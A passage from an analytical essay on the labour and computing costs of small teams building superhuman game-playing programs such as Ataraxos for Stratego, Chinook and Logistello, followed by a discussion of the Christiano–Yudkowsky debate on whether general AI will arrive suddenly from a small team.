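16 × 168 + 4 × 96 = 3,072 processor-hours

Ataraxos's whole training run cost $8,000 or less, which is at most about $2.60 an hour and roughly a five-hundredth of what DeepNash's cost. Ataraxos played about 160 million games, compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion, which explains a factor of 34. Each game must also have cost about a fifteenth as much, because of newer chips, a smaller system and a simulator the team wrote to run entirely on graphics processors.

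The evidence that Ataraxos plays Stratego well is unusually good. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played it 20 times over three weeks, knowing that the program would not adapt to him. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the match to July 2025. If the two were equally strong, the program would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 matches. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the world championship. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) gives 39 wins and two losses, which would make 41 games. Niemeijer's fee and bonuses came to $1,300, about a sixth of the training bill.

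The same methods also beat three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with eight pieces a side. They set records in two card games, Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, as well, so they are not specific to one game.

### Other small teams since 2025

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play an online war game in which each player expands an army across a mostly hidden map and tries to capture the enemy's base. Training took a week on four graphics processors, or 672 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,750 at the Stratego team's highest possible rate.

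The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial in 2026. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the community considers the best ever, and beat another top player 32 to 18. One of six ways of recalculating the ratings still gave a 25 per cent chance that somebody else was as strong, but the program's record against the leading players makes this unlikely. The game suits a computer, as five-minute chess did, because players have only half a second per turn.

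Straka's earlier attempt was his master's thesis, according to his web page *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io*. That program began by imitating human games, received extra rewards for sensible play, and reached the top 25. The new program learned only from winning and losing.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports another first by a team of two. Their program, Obscuro, beat the world's best player of Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

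### What the training bill leaves out

| Program | Authors | Final training run | Price of that run | Result against strong opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 1 | 12,300 processor-hours | $12,300 | 239 wins in 400 games against ELF |
| OLIVAW | 2 | About 310 machine-hours | $310, but free to the team | 1–2 against a former world champion |
| DeepNash | 34 | 1,024 nodes for 2–3 months | $3–4.5 million | 19–9 at the 2023 world championship |
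| Ataraxos | 6 | 3,072 processor-hours | Under $8,000 | 15–1, with four draws, against Niemeijer |
| Generals.io program | 3 | 672 processor-hours | $1,750 | 189–67 against the top player |

As with AlphaGo, these prices leave out the earlier experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run. Straka and colleagues report testing one setting with 20 one-day runs and another with eight two-day runs, each on one processor. Together these runs took 864 processor-hours, more than the final program took, and the team made at least two other large runs.

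Labour costs far more than either. If the six Stratego researchers each spent half their time on the project for one to two years, they put in three to six person-years. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, their labour would cost $300,000 to $600,000, about 40 to 75 times as much as the final run. Ten more full-sized runs would add only $80,000. By the earlier estimates, Logistello's labour cost only four to eight times as much as its computing.

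The labour needed for a new superhuman program has hardly changed, since the estimate for Logistello is also three to six person-years. But computing power is now so much cheaper that a university group can attempt games that would once have needed a company's budget.

Experience still matters a lot, as it did when Schaeffer turned from chess to checkers. These small teams draw their members from a small group of specialists who have worked on such programs for years. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, and Sandholm on Libratus. The search method in Ataraxos comes from a 2024 paper by Sokota, Wu of KataGo, Brown of Libratus and others.

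Someone without that experience can still repeat a known result. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists several free versions of AlphaZero that outsiders wrote from DeepMind's published descriptions, because DeepMind had not released its code. One began as a student course project and plays small games such as Othello on a six-by-six board.

This matters for judging AI coding agents, which write and test software on their own. An agent that builds a strong Go or Othello program today can draw on published code, settings and papers, some of which it probably saw in training. Success would show that repeating a known result now takes very little human work, but not that the agent could have found the method itself. A better test of the agent would be a game that no program plays well, with a limit on computing and matches against leading players.

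Few well-known games of that kind are left. Clubic names bridge and Diplomacy. A program beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but only in a simplified form without the bidding. In Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances, Meta's Cicero reached the top 10 per cent of an online league, and its creator called it human-level rather than superhuman.

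## How far does the lesson reach beyond these games?

Buro and Sheppard, each working almost alone, built programs stronger than the best humans at Othello and Scrabble, and eight or nine people did the same for checkers. These three games are very different, so perhaps a few people working for a few years can often build a program that surpasses the best humans at a narrow task.

Any one of the three cases proves that a small team can build a superhuman program for a narrow domain with modest resources. To test the much bigger claim that modest resources are usually enough, we would need a fair sample of narrow domains, and these programmers did not pick their games at random.

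### Picking a game one can win

Schaeffer writes that he could list valid scientific reasons for moving from chess to checkers, but deep down he knew the true answer was "I could win." He wanted to build a program that could beat a human world champion, and his chance of doing so was shrinking in chess, where he would soon be competing against IBM's money.

Schaeffer's ten years in chess make a useful comparison with Chinook because the programmer was the same. As a student he had set out to beat the world chess champion. In May 1989, days before he started on Chinook in earnest, his chess program Phoenix beat two of Canada's top fifty players at a tournament in Vancouver. Both were masters, and they were the strongest players it had ever beaten, but it also lost badly to a much weaker player at the same event. If Schaeffer spent a quarter to a half of his time on chess programs, those ten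 years come to between 2.5 and 5 person-years, about what Logistello took. That work produced a program that could sometimes beat a Canadian master.

An invented example shows how much this kind of choice can distort an average. Suppose that passing the best humans in ten games takes 2, 4, 8, 15, 30, 60, 120, 250, 500 and 1,000 person-years, and that no small team can put in more than 15. Small teams then succeed in four games, which take about 7 person-years on average. The average for all ten is 199. Anyone who looked only at the successes would underestimate that average by a factor of nearly 30, even if all their figures were correct.

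The programmers' judgement makes this worse, because they could often tell in advance which games were within reach. Failures are also hard to count. Schaeffer wrote a book about Chinook, and Buro and Sheppard published their methods, but programmers who give up on a game have little reason to write about it. We do at least know that many years of work on Go and bridge fell short.

### Go before 2016, and bridge

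According to Grace, Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. The program estimated how much territory each side's stones influenced. Almost half a century passed before a program beat a top professional.

Between 1980 and 2015, small teams took Go programs through most of the range of human skill, but not to the top. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimates that the programs improved by about one stone a year over that period. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and each is worth roughly one amateur rank. Thirty-five years at that pace covers roughly the distance from 30 kyu, a complete beginner, to 5 dan, a strong amateur. This fits his estimate that the best programs had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012. Zen, one of the strongest, was mostly the work of one programmer.

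Nobody knows how much work people put into Go programs. If an average of five people spent half their time on them from 1980 to 2015, the total would be about 87 person-years, enough to build more than twenty programs like Logistello. The true figure could easily be half or double that, but lack of effort does not seem to be the main problem.

The main problem was that neither of Logistello's tools, deep search and a quick formula for judging positions, worked well in Go. The first player can choose any of the board's 361 points. Even with perfect move ordering, a ten-ply alpha-beta search from the empty board would visit about 12 trillion final positions, compared with 200,000 in Othello. At Deep Blue's speed, the Go search would take 17 hours for one move. A program can search less deeply if it judges positions well, but nobody could write a quick formula that judged Go positions well enough.

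Go became practical for Wu to tackle by himself only after AlphaGo's neural networks had supplied that judgement. Luckily for their developers, the three programs of the 1990s needed only methods that already existed: alpha-beta search, simple statistics and random sampling. In a domain where the methods don't exist yet, inventing them may take more time and money than any other part of the project.

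Bridge is a less clear case. Schaeffer lists it among the fourteen games at the Computer Olympiad in August 1989, so programs were competing at it by then. In 2022 a program beat world champions, but at a simplified form of the game without the bidding. No program has a comparable record at the full game.

The bidding is where bridge differs most from Scrabble. Four players in two partnerships hold 13 cards each. Before any card is played, partners describe their hands to each other through bids whose meanings they have agreed in advance. At that point a player sees only 13 cards, and the other 39 can lie in the remaining three hands in

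39! / (13!)³ ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁶

different ways. After the bidding, one hand goes face up on the table. The player who controls it now sees 26 cards, and the other 26 can lie in the opponents' two hands in only about 10.4 million ways. A program can deal out a sample of these and play each one through, much as Maven did with its opponent's tiles.

Sampling helps less with bidding, partly because there are more possibilities. A bid is also a message, so its value depends on how the partner will understand it. A program that learned by playing with copies of itself might develop a private code that no human partner could follow.

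Still, bridge is a weaker example of a hard domain than Go. Nobody has counted the people who worked on bridge programs, and if only a handful ever did so seriously, the absence of a superhuman one may just reflect a lack of interest.

### What made the three games cheap

Games have long appealed to AI researchers because they avoid two difficulties of practical work. Schaeffer quotes a 1978 explanation by the computer scientist Alan Bierman. In business, medicine or law, it is hard to give a machine an accurate model of the world, and people often disagree about whether a decision was good. In checkers or chess, the machine can hold everything relevant about the game, and a match shows how well it plays.

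The rules of all three games are exact, so a program can list every legal move without ambiguity, even in unusual cases. Chinook's endgame databases depended on this because they were built by working backwards from finished games. If one rule had been vague, the resulting error would have spread through billions of positions.

The rules also give the programmer a perfect simulator, because a game of Othello played inside a computer is a real game of Othello. Buro could therefore get 60,000 training games using only computing time. Programmers can train a self-driving car in a simulator too, but the simulated road is only an approximation, and the program may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

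Scoring a game takes no judgement and almost no time. The computer counts discs or adds up points, so it can play hundreds of games overnight to compare two versions of a program.

Finally, people have weaknesses at these games that computers don't share, as the only decisive game of Chinook's 1995 match with Don Lafferty shows. Lafferty, one of the best players in the world, knew he was in trouble but headed for an ending he thought he could draw. Chinook had found many moves earlier that the ending was lost for him. On eleven of its last twelve moves, only one move kept the win, and Chinook looked it up and played it instantly each time. Lafferty had to make thirty moves in an hour and completed his thirtieth with seconds to spare.

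The strength of the human champions may also help explain why checkers took the most work of the three games. Tinsley made far fewer mistakes that a program could exploit than the Othello and Scrabble champions did.

Go and the full game of bridge also have exact rules, a perfect simulator and automatic scoring, so these features were not enough by themselves. In the three games that small teams mastered, a simple method of judging positions, combined with the search or sampling that computers of the time could manage, was also enough to outplay people. It is hard to know whether this will be true of a game before someone has tried it. A programmer who looked at the rules of Othello and Go in 1980 would have had some reason to expect Go to be harder, but not to expect a gap of about twenty years.

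Translation is a good narrow task on which to try the list, because a program can be far better than people at parts of it. Here is how translating a text from one language into another compares with Othello:

| Feature | Othello | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | The program can list every legal move | No rule lists the acceptable versions of a sentence |
| Perfect simulator | Self-play games are real games | A program can only guess how readers will take a sentence |
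| Instant scoring | The computer counts the discs | Someone who knows both languages has to judge, and judges disagree |
| Human weaknesses | People lose track of the flips | People are slow, get tired and know few languages, but they usually understand what the writer meant |

Buro had 11 million training positions. Judging that many sentences at two minutes each would take people about 367,000 hours, or 183 person-years. At the $50,000 per person-year assumed earlier, the labels alone would cost about $9 million. Buro's computers labeled his positions without any human judges.

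In practice, a team would avoid most of this expense by training on existing human translations, as AlphaGo first trained on human games. That could produce a very good program. But if the training rewards a close match with the human version, it penalises improvements as well as mistakes. To do better than the best translators, the team would need another source of feedback, and self-play doesn't provide one here.

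The final test would take much less time. If judges compared 400 passages without knowing which translation came from the program and preferred the program's version 55 per cent of the time, the result would be two standard errors from an even split. At ten minutes a passage, that takes 67 hours. So most of the human work in translation would go into the enormous number of small judgements needed for learning, whereas in Scrabble and Othello computers could handle both those judgements and the final test.

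In 2021, Christiano thought it quite plausible that ten competent people could build something significantly better than Google Translate. That was a much lower bar than beating the best human translators, because Google's product mostly handled huge volumes of text very cheaply. His guess suggests that small teams can still do well in a domain without a perfect simulator, provided that the leading product was not built for the highest quality.

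### Neglected fields and crowded ones

The programmers may also have needed few resources because hardly anyone else was working on these games. In online discussions with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano made a general version of this argument. If many people are already making steady progress on a problem, he would be surprised by a giant leap, because the easy improvements have already been found. And if a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. He presented both claims as tendencies rather than laws. On this view, a small team is unlikely to leap ahead in a field where large companies compete, as one programmer could in checkers.

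Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to end in disaster by default, had debated similar questions with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the later dispute, Hanson argued that the AI revolution would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution, with various people improving various technologies over decades and each invention helping with the next. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo had refuted the idea, suggested by Hanson's view, that progress in Go would be smooth.

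Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then recalculated using rating points. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. Programs had previously gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for the bigger computer used during play, and something more because ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences. This left seven to nine years, though he finally settled on about ten. Yudkowsky was suspicious of the exercise because a person looking back can often find some measure that makes progress look smooth. He considered going from strong amateur to top professional level in four years a huge leap on any measure.

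Even a Go result ten years ahead of trend would fit Christiano's argument, because individual programmers had set the earlier pace and then a large laboratory began working on the game. He said that very little money had gone into Go before that, which left room for a jump.

Forecasts from the time also support this. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the recent rate. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters later gave AlphaGo only a 20 per cent chance against Lee Sedol. A reader checked and found that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had put the chance at 65 per cent the day before the match. By then it was widely known that DeepMind's program had beaten Fan Hui. Extrapolating from the small teams' progress gave a date years too late, but people who had seen what the large team could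 do were much less surprised.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that general AI, meaning a system that can learn nearly any task, may not come from the crowded part of the field. His example was EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from unusually little play. The best comparable earlier program would have needed four times as much, according to an outside estimate. DeepMind had put a lot of effort into Atari, so Yudkowsky thought this was the kind of jump that Christiano's view ruled out.

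Christiano answered that few people had worked on learning Atari games from so little data, and that a small academic group had held the previous record. He guessed that the two years before had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. He would have given an event like this roughly a 10 per cent chance. Yudkowsky replied that if neglect explains a jump in Atari, it could also explain one in general AI, where the decisive method might also be something that hardly anyone had tried to improve for a couple of years.

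Christiano and Yudkowsky's real disagreement is over whether the decisive work has to happen in a crowded area. Christiano accepted that his view depends on this, and on far more effort going into that area than even language models received in 2021. Yudkowsky sees no reason why it has to happen there. He adds that a slightly weaker version of a breakthrough may exist beforehand and still not attract money, because it isn't exciting enough to persuade a board to invest $100 million. Investors also don't reliably anticipate events. Yudkowsky had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, several weeks before share prices moved sharply, even though far more people can trade shares than can build AI.

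Christiano's closest historical exception is the atomic bomb, which changed what was possible very suddenly. But he estimates that the United States accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending at the time, and that the bomb project took a couple of per cent of the US total. Even if general AI arrived as suddenly as the bomb, this example would not suggest that a small team was the most likely to build it.

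Another participant in the online debate drew the opposite conclusion about team size, comparing the first world-changing AI to a surprise hit from a small video game studio. A handful of people with a new idea can sometimes earn tens of millions of dollars from such a game. By contrast, a company building self-driving cars has to raise billions before it has much to sell. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't show which kind of project general AI is.

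It is also hard to decide what counts as a field. One critic of Christiano pointed out that small start-ups often succeed where large companies fail, although the large companies had every reason to try. AlphaGo came from a neglected field if we count only Go programming, but from a busy one if we count neural networks in general, so someone who draws the boundary after the event can make either theory fit.

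The three games support the modest half of Christiano's argument, that small teams can move quickly where few others have tried. Bridge suggests that neglect isn't enough, because a problem can be hard even when few people are competing to solve it. None of these games provides much evidence about the disputed half, because nobody was trying to build a general system with them.

### The opposite lesson, and the price of general systems

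In 1996, Chinook's builders wrote that they had spent an "enormous amount of time and resources" to dominate humans in a simple domain. They wondered how much *knowledge engineering*, the work of putting what people know into a program, harder problems would require.

Ten person-years looks small next to Deep Blue, but large for a children's game with 32 squares and two kinds of piece. Bugs also gave the team good reason to worry about programs that need more knowledge. Chinook's only loss in 1994 and 1995 came from an "and" in its checkers knowledge that should have been an "or". The team had introduced the error while fixing another bug after the 1994 US championship. It took two months to find, and an outside researcher found it while using the code for his own work. A program with knowledge of medicine or law would need vastly more such rules, and any of them could be wrong.

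But the worry made sense only if people went on writing such rules by hand. Buro had already avoided most of that work in Othello, and the companies that build general AI systems in 2026 avoid it on a far larger scale. They train a big neural network on huge amounts of text and other data, then train it further on tasks and human feedback. Much of the expense has moved from writing down knowledge to computing.

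In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected that figure to grow a great deal. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled after the first quarter and the technology site Tom's Hardware reported. Capital spending is not the same as research spending, and some of this money pays for ordinary cloud services and other business, so the total is not the price of any one AI system. Even so, a thousandth of it would be $725 million, more than 70 times the rough estimate for the whole Deep Blue project.

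This supports Christiano's premise that the field as a whole is crowded. It doesn't show that the companies are spending the money on the method that will matter most, which Yudkowsky doubts.

A head count for a general system would be harder to interpret than the one for Chinook, because it would have to include chip designers, data centre staff and the people who rate the system's answers, as well as the researchers. Full cost, as defined for the three games, would also include work taken over from others. For a system trained on a large share of the world's published writing, that means the labour of millions of authors, which nobody could sensibly estimate.

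On the most optimistic reading of the three games, it would be a bargain to build superhuman programs for one task after another instead. Suppose all the work in an economy divided neatly into 10,000 narrow tasks, and each cost as much as checkers. At ten person-years per task and $100,000 per person-year, the whole set would cost $10 billion, or 1.4 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

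The weak point in this sum is the assumption that the other tasks are like checkers. Schaeffer contrasts the small, fixed setting of a board game with ordinary life, where the rules often change and people affect each other in endless ways. A nurse, for example, has to notice which of several problems matters most and may not find out for days whether the decision was right. Before a small team could start on a task like that, somebody would have to define where it begins and ends and find a way to score it. The inventors of checkers, Othello and Scrabble had already done this for their games.
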